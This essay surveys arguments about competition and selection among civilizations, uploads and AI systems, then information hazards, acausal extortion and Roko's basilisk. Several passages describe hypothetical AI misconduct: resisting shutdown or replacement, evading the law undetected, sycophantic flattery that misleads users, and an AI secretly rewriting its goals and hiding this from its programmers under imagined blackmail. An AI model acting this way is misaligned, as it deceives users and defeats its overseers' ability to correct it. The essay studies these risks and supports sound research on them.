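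Civilizations don't have to be identical for part of this argument to work. Suppose humans and two alien species would each fill the universe with something different, and we have no idea whose choice would be best. The expected value is then the same whichever of them wins. But people usually think they have some idea. Creatures with feelings and families like ours might be more likely than the average alien to create things we would value, unless selection had removed such differences. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* says that researchers have barely compared what different civilizations would create, although estimates of how common such civilizations are have improved.

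### Dividing space by agreement

Competition might not decide the outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how the future could turn out nearly as well as possible if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. The essay lists evolutionary forces among the obstacles. Even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view, they might collectively fail to act on it, and competition would then shape the future in ways no one chose.

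MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether selection might favour altruists, who have a reason to save more and perhaps to have more children. They doubt it, because a patient agent can just as easily be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. Selection might also have too little time to work if people make the most important decisions soon.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant human civilization and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all other reachable galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI might make such contracts easier to negotiate and enforce.

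Trade works less well between groups that value every extra galaxy equally, because a galaxy gained by one is usually lost by another. The exception is when the same resources can satisfy both, as when one group wants minds to be happy and another wants them to be wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect altruists to start as a larger share of the people who value galaxies this way than of the whole population. Their rough guess is ten times larger, so if one person in 100 were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would make up about 10% of the people with such values.

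The Locusts and the Eudaimonians might also be an exception, because they want different things. The Locusts want to reach each star first but have little use for whatever burns too slowly to help them expand. The Eudaimonians could help them spread in exchange for what remains, and both would do better than if they raced. The deal would have to hold after the Locusts had moved on, and in Hanson's model there is little reason to expect anyone at the frontier to enforce it. It would be easier to enforce before the first seeds left, while each side could still stop the other from launching.

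## Whether selection among AI systems and copied minds removes what people value

Selection could change what minds are like long before anyone launches a seed towards another star. People may one day share the economy with AI systems and uploads (computer emulations of scanned human brains). Both could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection that takes thousands of years in biological populations might take weeks among them.

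Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, used uploads to criticise what he called the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good because it has led from microbes to minds. He argued that this record is weak evidence, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers would still find themselves on one of the others, looking back on a long history of progress. He also argued that the trend need not continue, even if the rise of intelligence was inevitable.

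### Outsourced minds and joyless work

In Bostrom's first scenario, an upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can buy time on a module, a piece of mind software that does only arithmetic. It then hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and another to run its personal life according to its goals. Each purchase makes it more productive. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they produce less and are gradually outcompeted. The economy may end up full of complex structures, some much cleverer than any person, and none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which most of us value only for the people in them, but these structures would have no people in them.

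He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a mind on a computer could matter just as much. The loss would be having nobody left to enjoy the wealth. This might not happen, because the most efficient combination of mental modules may resemble a human mind if an arithmetic module works well only with a language module made to fit it, and both need a matching module for decisions. But human minds are suited to the limits of human brains, and uploads could copy and connect modules in ways that neurons cannot.

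In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything they enjoy. Friendship, jokes, sport and art come from tendencies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but the fittest workers of the future may do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

### Why present preferences may be temporary

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to children rather than a desire for descendants. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our preferences do not maximize our fitness in today's world. If technology stopped changing, he would expect selection to close the gap, either by making people want descendants for their own sake or by making them dislike birth control. Culture could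 do this faster than genes. He cites the Hutterites, a Christian group that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human population growth is limited because people want few children and each child takes many years to grow up, but neither would limit the number of uploads. Suppose that each upload earns 1,000 times what it needs to survive and that their number doubles every week. Their income would fall to subsistence level in about ten weeks if the economy didn't grow, and about one day later if it doubled every year.

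If uploads working full time earn only enough to pay for the computers they run on, an upload that spends a tenth of its working time playing music cannot pay for its computer. People in today's rich societies can afford such activities, so these societies are a poor guide to what would survive in that economy.

### Whether play could survive as display

The disequilibrium does not explain why people dance and tell jokes, since our ancestors did apparently useless things long before contraception. One explanation is that such behaviour is a signal that is hard to fake. A peacock's huge tail shows that it is healthy, because a sick peacock could not sustain one. Future minds might similarly have to be playful, or even conscious, to prove their quality to others.

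Bostrom can't rule this out but doubts it. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. They may also be able to prove their quality using fewer resources. A bank considering a loan checks the applicant's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch, and an auditor might inspect a mind just as directly. Even if display survived, it might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

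Inspection would remove one reason for play but might help other preferences survive. If others can see that an agent is proud or dislikes unfairness, the agent can win more resources, as in the bargaining examples. But selection would then favour whichever preferences led others to treat the agent better, and these might have nothing to do with enjoyment.

### Why a single country could not solve the problem

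Agents who value enjoyment could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying out. They could also survive in the same numbers but become a tiny fraction of the population. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to live well may mind that outcome much less than someone who wants as many good lives as possible.

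Preventing the competitors from arising would be very difficult. Even if computers copied minds perfectly, a copy could change in character as it learned, improved itself or added new modules. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up their leisure.

Bostrom therefore suggests changing which agents prosper, for instance by taxing outsourcing. Suppose there are equal numbers of outsourcers, who each produce 100 units a year, and hobbyists, who each produce 90. If a government takes 5% of the outsourcers' output and gives it to the hobbyists, each agent ends up with 95 units. If the number of copies agents make depends only on their income, the two groups stay equal in number.

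People who want hobbyists to survive might not voluntarily pay to support them. Even if saving them were worth $50 to each of a million people, each person's $50 would be only a millionth of the total, so everyone would have a reason to keep it and hope that others pay. Bostrom adds that the outsourcers might steal from the hobbyists or influence the law in their own favour, and that the hobbyists' values might change.

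A country with this tax produces an average of 95 units per head, while a neighbour with only outsourcers produces 100. The tax stops selection within the country but not between countries, and the country may abandon it as soon as it realises that it will fall behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain the policy, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and therefore no outside rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that includes its own enforcement.

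The hobbyists might instead use the strategy of the Eudaimonians, who race as hard as everyone else and enjoy themselves afterwards. This would be a better answer to joyless work than to outsourcing, because once an upload has replaced itself module by module, there may be nobody left to enjoy anything, unless it has kept a copy of its earlier self and arranged for someone to run it.

Bostrom doesn't predict that either scenario will happen. He recommends agnosticism about whether competition will favour such minds, because we have no strong reason to believe or reject that assumption. He also leaves open what people should do now, because a singleton could prevent this loss but could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

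### The argument that AI systems will become selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument about AI systems and is less agnostic about the outcome. It has four premises:

- AI systems vary, because different users want them for different tasks and give them different goals and limits.
- New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate successful designs.
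- Some kinds of system spread faster than others.
- This kind of selection usually favours selfish behaviour.

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the first three as general conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He thinks competition will weaken safety measures and cause selection to shape AI systems more than their designers do. Since AI systems can copy and change themselves quickly, millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

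Behaviour is "selfish" here if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. When a male lion kills another male's cubs, the mother mates again sooner, which helps the killer's genes spread even though he has no such plan. By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even if it does exactly what its owner asked. So showing that AI systems will be selfish is not enough to show that humans will lose control of them.

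Hendrycks supports the larger claim with examples. In one, a company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another company tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Managers are also more likely to keep a system that many of their daily operations depend on than one they can easily switch off. A system that only seems useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

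He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their makers did not expect. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but weaker evidence that they will choose systems that disobey them.

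Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits change from one generation to the next. If every new system has exactly the same traits as the one it came from, the average level of a trait changes in each generation by

Cov(w, z) / W

z is how strongly a system has the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and W is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer.

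Suppose half of all AI systems resist being switched off. If developers make 0.9 copies of each of these and 1.1 copies of each of the others, the resisters' share falls from 50% to 45% in one generation. If the numbers are swapped, it rises to 55%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. The first three premises imply that selection will occur, but the argument relies on the fourth to show that selection will favour selfishness.

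### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, variations are mostly small and undirected, and parents pass their traits on in separate branching lines. They consider AI development less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from rivals' systems, sometimes redesign a system from scratch and, most importantly, use some foresight in deciding which systems to build on.

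Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or refused to breed from them, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Dogs varied, inherited traits and left different numbers of offspring, yet selection made them less aggressive towards us. In wild animals, whose breeding humans don't control, self-preservation and competition for resources nearly always increase fitness.

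By this definition, AI systems were still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because humans decided which ones to develop and release. They point out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. This becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of the designing and choosing of their successors. They reply that an intelligent AI system would plan its successors too, so this selection would not be blind either. But that planning protects people only if the system is planning for something people want.

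A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for killing efficiently will get systems that do. Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks's argument. They expect that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, selection will favour dominance and self-preservation, which would put people in grave danger.

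### Who selects AI systems, and for what

The two sides agree on what blind selection would do, but disagree about how much control people will keep and what they will use it for. Developers who select for obedience compete with developers who care only about profit. If the profit-seekers grow faster, obedience may become less common even though every developer chooses deliberately. Similarly, each of Bostrom's uploads has a good reason to hire the next module, but none of them wants the result.

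Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Flying has become much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because customers avoid unsafe airlines and governments enforce standards. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious failures in its security, partly because of the legal settlements. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses, can fail in more ways, and is difficult even for engineers to understand. But selection can produce safe traits without such understanding. Breeders produced gentle dogs without knowing anything about DNA, although breeding has also repeatedly produced poisonous potatoes.

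Users may not notice when an AI system has misled them, whereas passengers know when a plane has crashed. Suppose one assistant is worth 80 to its buyer and seems to be. A second is worth only 70 but seems to be worth 85 because it flatters the buyer, so a careful buyer picks the second. Boudry and Friederich discuss systems that deliberately hide their selfishness, and object that such a system must already be selfish. They add that designers would have to overlook a gradual increase in selfishness over many generations. But the flattering assistant doesn't need a hidden plan to spread, because buyers mistake its flattery for quality.

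Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects AI systems to become submissive or sycophantic, trying to please users rather than dominate them or seek power. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die, so natural selection gave them a drive to survive and compete. A language model produces answers for someone else, and if the electricity fails, it stops without trying to restore the supply. People select AI systems for usefulness when they choose between products, and human feedback during training strengthens the responses that people like. Sycophancy can also be dangerous. Heylighen reports that chatbots have encouraged users' unhealthy thinking, and that some users became psychotic or killed themselves.

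Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, so finding more of it would not show which of them is right. Their predictions differ when a system could stay in use by acting against its user's wishes. For example, Heylighen's argument suggests that a system will help a user who wants to switch to a competitor, while Hendrycks's suggests that systems that make switching difficult will become more common, because users abandon the others.

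Researchers could test this by comparing the versions that developers kept and built on with those they discarded. They would need to measure how often each version misled users or resisted replacement, and check whether these traits became more common from one generation to the next. Hendrycks, Heylighen, and Boudry and Friederich do not provide this comparison. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge emerging signs of deception in AI systems, but these do not show whether selection is making deception more or less common.

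The test would also have to distinguish selection from instrumental convergence. An AI system may resist replacement because it couldn't finish its task if it were replaced, even if developers have always discarded systems that resisted. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that a realistic utility function would require more computation than any physical system could do. But a system doesn't have to calculate the value of every possible outcome to recognise that it can't finish a job once it's switched off.

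### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

People might lose control of the future even if no AI system ever disobeyed them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming, although no one ever decided that humanity should farm.

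A future like this might not be bad. Assadi defines it by the lack of choice, and many good things in today's world came from competition. He considers three conditions that could prevent such a future.

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but have unwanted results, as Bostrom's singleton would. Assadi points out that political units have tended to become larger, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny part of the time the earth will remain habitable.

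Independent groups could also cooperate without a government above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. States could similarly pay deposits they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

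A jointly built machine is only as reliable as the people who check it. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

The third possibility is that defence becomes much easier than attack, so that a group can ignore more efficient rivals. Before ships could reach remote islands such as the Andamans, the people there could go on hunting and gathering, however many farmers lived on the mainland. With such a defensive advantage, hobbyists could survive without a tax on outsourcers. But a strong defence would protect a cruel society as well as a kind one. It would also not stop more efficient agents from taking most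 of the unclaimed resources first.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. For example, probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% give a lower bound of 21%. If all three are the same, they must be below about 22% to bring the bound under 1%, so each condition would have to be at least 78% likely once the others had failed. Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers. He uses the calculation to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility.

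The bound is slightly too high if competition could by luck produce an outcome that people would have chosen. It also leaves out human extinction and a takeover by AI systems. A 10% chance that one of these happened first would lower the 21% to about 19%.

### Value lock-in

A world government could still drift away from the values of its founders. Value lock-in would prevent this by fixing the government's values and ending selection among them. Assadi thinks AGI could make this possible if it made the important decisions and enforced the laws. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI system need not die. It could keep a detailed record of the values it was supposed to follow, and restore an earlier version of itself if its goals changed.

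Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans" chose the AI system's goals. The group could be small, and everyone else might hate its choice. Lock-in would also stop people from correcting mistakes. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, many would have made slavery permanent. Returning an AI system to an earlier version would remove any corruption, but also any moral insight it had gained since then.

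A singleton might avoid some of this danger by keeping very little fixed. Bostrom suggests that it could permit new ideas and experiments, and intervene only when they threatened its basic laws. But those in charge would use the values they already had to decide which changes were a threat.

A bad world government might be very hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the elites of a global totalitarian state would have no free country to compare their own with. The state could also stagnate without falling behind any other country. Competition between countries removes some good practices, but it also makes bad ones less likely to last. Assadi therefore thinks promoting cooperation between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government, and that people should think carefully before trying either.

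### Whether present values are already drifting

Bostrom fears that competition will remove good values, while Hanson argues that too little competition has already let our values drift. In his account, competition between armies, and later between businesses, used to keep cultures well adapted to their circumstances. Since about 1900, nations and then activist movements have gained more control over business, while wealth, health and peace have let people indulge moral preferences that suited small bands of foragers. As a result, he thinks, fast cultural change without strong selection has made many shared values maladaptive, so societies that hold them are less likely to last.

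If this continues, Hanson expects our civilization to lose much of what it cherishes. It might even fall, and isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace it. He thinks creating a world government to protect present values from competition would be a mistake, because he considers these values neither stable nor especially precious. To preserve something unusual, such as open inquiry, people would have to make it part of a culture that can compete. He favours giving capitalism control over most things, because he considers it the strongest adaptive force available today. He doesn't think human-level AI would solve the problem by itself, but he is somewhat hopeful because capitalists make, own and shape AI systems.

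Assadi also notices that many modern practices seem to put societies at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that such practices survive partly because technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the best institutions for any one stage of its development. If technological progress slowed, competition might become decisive again even if no one tried to revive it. It would then be hard to tell whether a practice had survived because societies were free to keep it without harm or because it was a mistake whose harm had not yet appeared.

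That a value is maladaptive doesn't make it wrong. Bostrom observes that a plague might prove fitter than all mammals by killing them, and nobody would think this a good result. Hanson's practical point remains that people can't act on a value in the far future if everyone who holds it has disappeared. But his remedy could also fail by the standards of people who hold such values, because open inquiry might survive under capitalism only while it was profitable, just as Bostrom's uploads abandon everything that someone else can do more cheaply.

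## Whether studying hostile agents is hazardous or worthwhile

A victim can calculate how rarely to give in, and an extortionist can use the same calculation to work out how often victims must give in for threats to be worth making. Research on hostile agents might therefore help to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed many types but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to help someone do harm, as the idea of a fission bomb might be for a capable physicist. An attention hazard arises from drawing attention to a particularly effective option, even one that is already public. Information can also harm the person who learns it, by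 causing distress or by making it harder to hold firm in a conflict.

### Giving ideas to people who make threats

Macé and colleagues described how training might make AI systems spiteful, so that developers could avoid it, but a malicious developer could use the same description as instructions. Research on defence can also help attackers. An attacker has countless ways to do harm and has to find out which are most effective, so Bostrom warns that if we concentrate on defending against viruses, we may suggest to an enemy that viruses make promising weapons.

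One reply is that most of these ideas are old. Kidnappers demanded ransoms long before game theory existed, and a developer who wanted a cruel AI system could train one by rewarding cruelty. Bostrom doesn't think this settles the matter, because each new discussion makes a known idea more prominent.

One way to judge whether information is hazardous is to ask which side gains more from it. Bostrom suggests that the United States might choose not to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do. By this test, it seems safe to publish the result that making threats stops being worthwhile when targets rarely yield. Targets can use this result to decide to yield less often, while extortionists can learn what works by trying it. A list of the ways to cause extreme suffering with the fewest resources would mainly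 help extortionists, and research on surrogate goals doesn't require one.

When researchers can't tell which side an idea would help, they can release it slowly. A LessWrong post called *Information hazards* compares this to software companies testing a new feature on a few users before giving it to everyone. Bostrom recommends publishing more when the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth. A reader who learns that threats can benefit whoever makes them, even if they usually fail, should also learn how a target can remove the incentive to make them.

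### Threats that work only on those who consider them

Blackmail can't work on someone who doesn't know about it. In the earlier example, a threatener demands something worth 10 and loses 1 by carrying out the threat, so threats pay if the target yields more than one time in eleven. Suppose now that the target considers the threat with probability m, and yields with probability q if it does. The threatener gains an average of

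10mq − (1 − mq)

which is positive only if mq is above 1/11. If the target considers half of all threats, q must be above 2/11, or about 18%. If it considers fewer than one in eleven, threats lose money even if it yields to every threat it considers.

This assumes that the threatener also punishes targets that never considered the threat. If it can tell who did, and punishes only those who considered the threat and refused, its average gain is

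m × (10q − (1 − q))

This is positive whenever q is above 1/11, no matter how small m is. Not knowing about the threat then protects only the people who don't know, and anyone who explains it to them puts them at risk.

An ordinary extortionist can send the target a letter, so ignorance is a serious defence mainly against acausal threats. In these, the threatener cannot affect the target before the target decides, perhaps because it is too far away or does not exist yet. The target therefore has to work out the threat by imagining what such an agent would do.

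A target can also defend itself by reducing q. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to extort the same victim, whereas successful bargaining encourages others to trade. An agent can therefore refuse threats and still accept offers. It also doesn't have to refuse every time. In a comment quoted on the LessWrong page *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who demands $6 when he thinks $5 is fair, and who will otherwise leave them both with nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would average slightly less than $5 and gain nothing by demanding more than $5. If the two honestly disagree about what is fair, they will still usually make a deal.

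Such a policy can be hard to keep when refusing might be disastrous. The law review article *Is Resistance Futile?* discusses this problem after the Trump administration's efforts in 2025 to punish law firms, universities and others. It connects the problem to an old debate about whether people should judge each act by its consequences or follow rules that have good consequences overall. A law firm that considers only its own case may decide it is better off giving in, even if all firms would be safer with a rule of refusing.

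### What ignorance costs

An agent may also want to avoid learning about its rivals so that they cannot intimidate it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it in time, but this cannot intimidate a driver who never looks. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the future consequences of their actions can end up racing to bind themselves before they learn what others have done. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and yield when someone else has already committed.

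Committing early is dangerous because the agent knows very little when it does so. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

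Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of land, and B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war. If B instead used Yudkowsky's policy, it would accept A's demand with a probability slightly below 75%. They would fight about a quarter of the time, and A would gain nothing by asking for more than 50.

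Ignorance also prevents trade. Suppose an agent receives 100 messages. Ninety are offers of trades worth 2 units each, and the other ten are demands for 5 units each, backed by threats to do 8 units of damage each. If the agent reads nothing and threateners leave it alone, it gets nothing. If it reads everything, accepts the trades and pays every demand, it gets 180 − 50 = 130. If it accepts the trades but refuses every demand, it gets 180 − 80 = 100 when all the threats are carried out, and 180 when its policy deters anyone from threatening it.

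Ignorance looks better if the threats are worse. If each of the ten threateners demands 25 units and can do 30 units of damage, an agent that reads everything ends up with −70 if it gives in to them all, and −120 if it refuses and they all carry out their threats. A policy of refusing is then better than ignorance only if it deters at least five of the ten.

Agents that can share information safely have even more to lose by staying ignorant. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* notes that computer systems might be much better than people at showing others how they work. An AI system that refused to examine how other agents work could therefore miss agreements that no human negotiator could have reached.

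### AI systems that imagine hostile minds

People can imagine a superintelligence only vaguely, but an advanced AI system might model one in detail. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI safety, recommends that developers keep an AI system from thinking about alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences unless the developers are extremely confident in the system's values and robustness.

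One fear is that a system that predicts a hostile superintelligence in enough detail would in effect be running one. The simulated superintelligence might then find a weakness in its host and influence what the host does. This could happen only if the model were detailed enough to make its own plans and those plans could affect the host. Most predictions need a far less detailed model. For example, a detective can predict that a burglar will try the back door without simulating a mind that wants to steal.

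A commenter on the page found this fear unconvincing, because a system with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, and its developers would need to make it a good judge of its own robustness anyway. The reply describes a system that its designers have deliberately limited to a fraction of what it could do. If this system modelled a smaller, hostile mind without the same limits, that mind could be more dangerous than the system.

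A system could also come to believe that it is in a simulation, as Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs 999 copies of our AI, all with the same experiences as the original. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the thousand, it will be 99.9% sure that it is a copy. This matters if its goal refers to the causes of what it observes, such as doing what the people typing its instructions really want. It may then conclude that the simulator produces the typing, and serve the simulator instead.

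The distant superintelligence doesn't have to send anything to Earth, because our system only has to predict that it would run the copies. It can therefore influence our system only if the system thinks about what causes its experiences and has goals that depend on its beliefs about those causes. Our system must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a logical decision theory, which takes account of links between agents' decisions even when neither decision causes the other. Arbital suggests relying more on signals that developers control directly, because a distant simulator can't press a real button on Earth.

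One commenter called extreme confidence about being in a simulation a failure of learning, which the system could correct once its predictions had failed often enough. Suppose it starts with odds of 99,999 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and thinks a simulator would reveal itself on any given day with a probability of one half. Each uneventful day halves the odds, so after 17 days the system thinks it is probably in the real world. But a simulator that wanted to fool it would give every copy the same experiences as the original until the decisive moment, so the system could learn nothing from uneventful days.

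Another comment points out that the belief might be correct. If our system can accurately predict whether a distant superintelligence runs the copies, the superintelligence has a reason to run them, and doing so would use few resources compared with what it might gain. A method that only removes false beliefs would then give no protection.

The last of these dangers is blackmail. The system might imagine a paperclip maximizer and conclude that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the system immediately rewrites itself to want paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. This works only if the system can model the blackmailer accurately, takes seriously the threats of agents it has only imagined, and gives in to them. A firm policy of refusing would remove the blackmailer's motive.

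Arbital argues that no known task requires an AI system to think about distant superintelligences, unless people have given it full autonomy. But a curious system would naturally consider them, for instance when asked why astronomers have found no aliens. A commenter doubted that developers could stop a sophisticated system from imagining what humans have already imagined. Training it to refuse acausal threats may therefore be more practical than keeping it ignorant of them. These dangers give human game theorists little reason to stop working, because people cannot model a superintelligence in nearly enough detail for the dangers to arise.

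### Whether a simulated mind can be wronged

Modelling hostile agents might also harm the modelled minds. Arbital uses the word "mindcrime" for the wrong an AI system might commit by modelling a civilization that contains sapient beings. If a mind on a computer can matter as much as a biological one, as Bostrom believes, simulating a war in full detail could create people and make them suffer through it.

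Game-theoretic models are far too simple to matter morally. Fearon's model represents a country by its chance of winning and its cost of fighting, and nobody thinks such a model can suffer. A complete emulation of a human brain might well have interests. A model may become detailed enough to matter morally somewhere between these two, but nobody knows how much detail that takes.

The number of models affects how much is at stake. Suppose an AI system predicts how a million people would respond to a threat by modelling each of them, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that models of this kind are conscious. The expected number of conscious models is 1,000, but either all million are conscious or none are. So there is a 99.9% chance that the system wrongs nobody and a 0.1% chance that it frightens a million conscious minds.

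Agents might be able to predict each other without such models. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the LessWrong moderator Raemon quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that distant civilizations would reach agreements more efficiently by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other than by running simulations. Proving that a rival will keep a promise creates nobody who could suffer. Arguments and proofs would not be enough if, as Clifton suggests, civilizations can discover some facts, such as a rival's willingness to fight, only through enormous simulations.

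### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a threat from a machine that did not exist yet. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the argument drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which two agents who know how each other reasons can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they live at different times. Roko noticed that the later agent could apparently use this mutual knowledge to blackmail the earlier one. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob will one day exist and knows exactly how he will work. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice then seems to have a reason to pay before Bob exists.

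Roko applied this to a future superintelligence designed to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Such a machine would want people to build it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about risks to humanity's survival but did not spend all their disposable income on reducing them. Roko thought it would especially target people who had considered this argument, because they could better predict what it would do. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes a version in which the machine copies the person and tortures the copy.

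The argument became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put people in danger. Roko concluded that nobody should build such a machine, though some later accounts treated the argument as a plea for donations.

Most people who discussed the argument on LessWrong rejected it. Once the machine exists, punishing people uses resources and cannot change when it was built. In terms of the earlier formula, the machine can no longer gain the 10, and would only lose 1 by punishing.

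This objection is not quite enough, because it would also rule out cooperation between agents who live at different times. Yudkowsky gave another objection in 2014, which was that the machine is best off if people believe in the punishment and it never has to carry it out. The threat therefore works only on someone who knows the machine well enough to be sure it isn't bluffing, and he thought nobody on Earth did. Even someone who did could adopt a policy of refusing. Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that a machine that did what humanity wanted on reflection would not torture people for this.

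It is also unclear which machine to obey, because for any imagined machine that would punish people for not helping to build it, one can imagine another that would punish them for helping.

These objections apply better to people than to AI systems. A commenter on Raemon's post accepts that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AI systems, but worries that it might become possible once advanced AI systems exist and can model each other.

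### What the ban achieved

Yudkowsky answered Roko with an angry comment, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. He wrote that thinking about blackmailers in sufficient detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He also wanted to prevent nightmares, since Roko had reported that the idea was giving terrible ones to someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded.

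Yudkowsky later said he had never believed Roko's version but was afraid that someone might find a variant that worked. He reasoned that readers had nothing to gain from the idea, so even a small risk justified deleting the post. The argument was otherwise good, but deleting the post did not make people less likely to hear of the idea.

The ban made the idea famous. For several years the main source on the incident was RationalWiki, whose editors misunderstood the argument and assumed that LessWrong users believed it. The users could not easily correct this on LessWrong, where the subject was still banned. In 2014 Slate published an article calling the idea the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, it also brought the couple together. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*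 reports that Roko came to regret the post.

Bostrom describes the same effect in the case of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Trying to hide an idea can also lead an enemy to think it is valuable. Still, these cases are weak evidence about secrecy in general, because nobody hears about successfully suppressed ideas.

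The episode has also damaged the reputation of people who study AI risk. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critical blog post, uses it against Yudkowsky, an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a signalling hazard. Serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, or study it with needless formalism to set themselves apart. A commenter on Arbital made a similar complaint about simulated superintelligences, arguing that if AI safety researchers often raise strange worries that turn out to be baseless, nobody will listen when they raise a real one.

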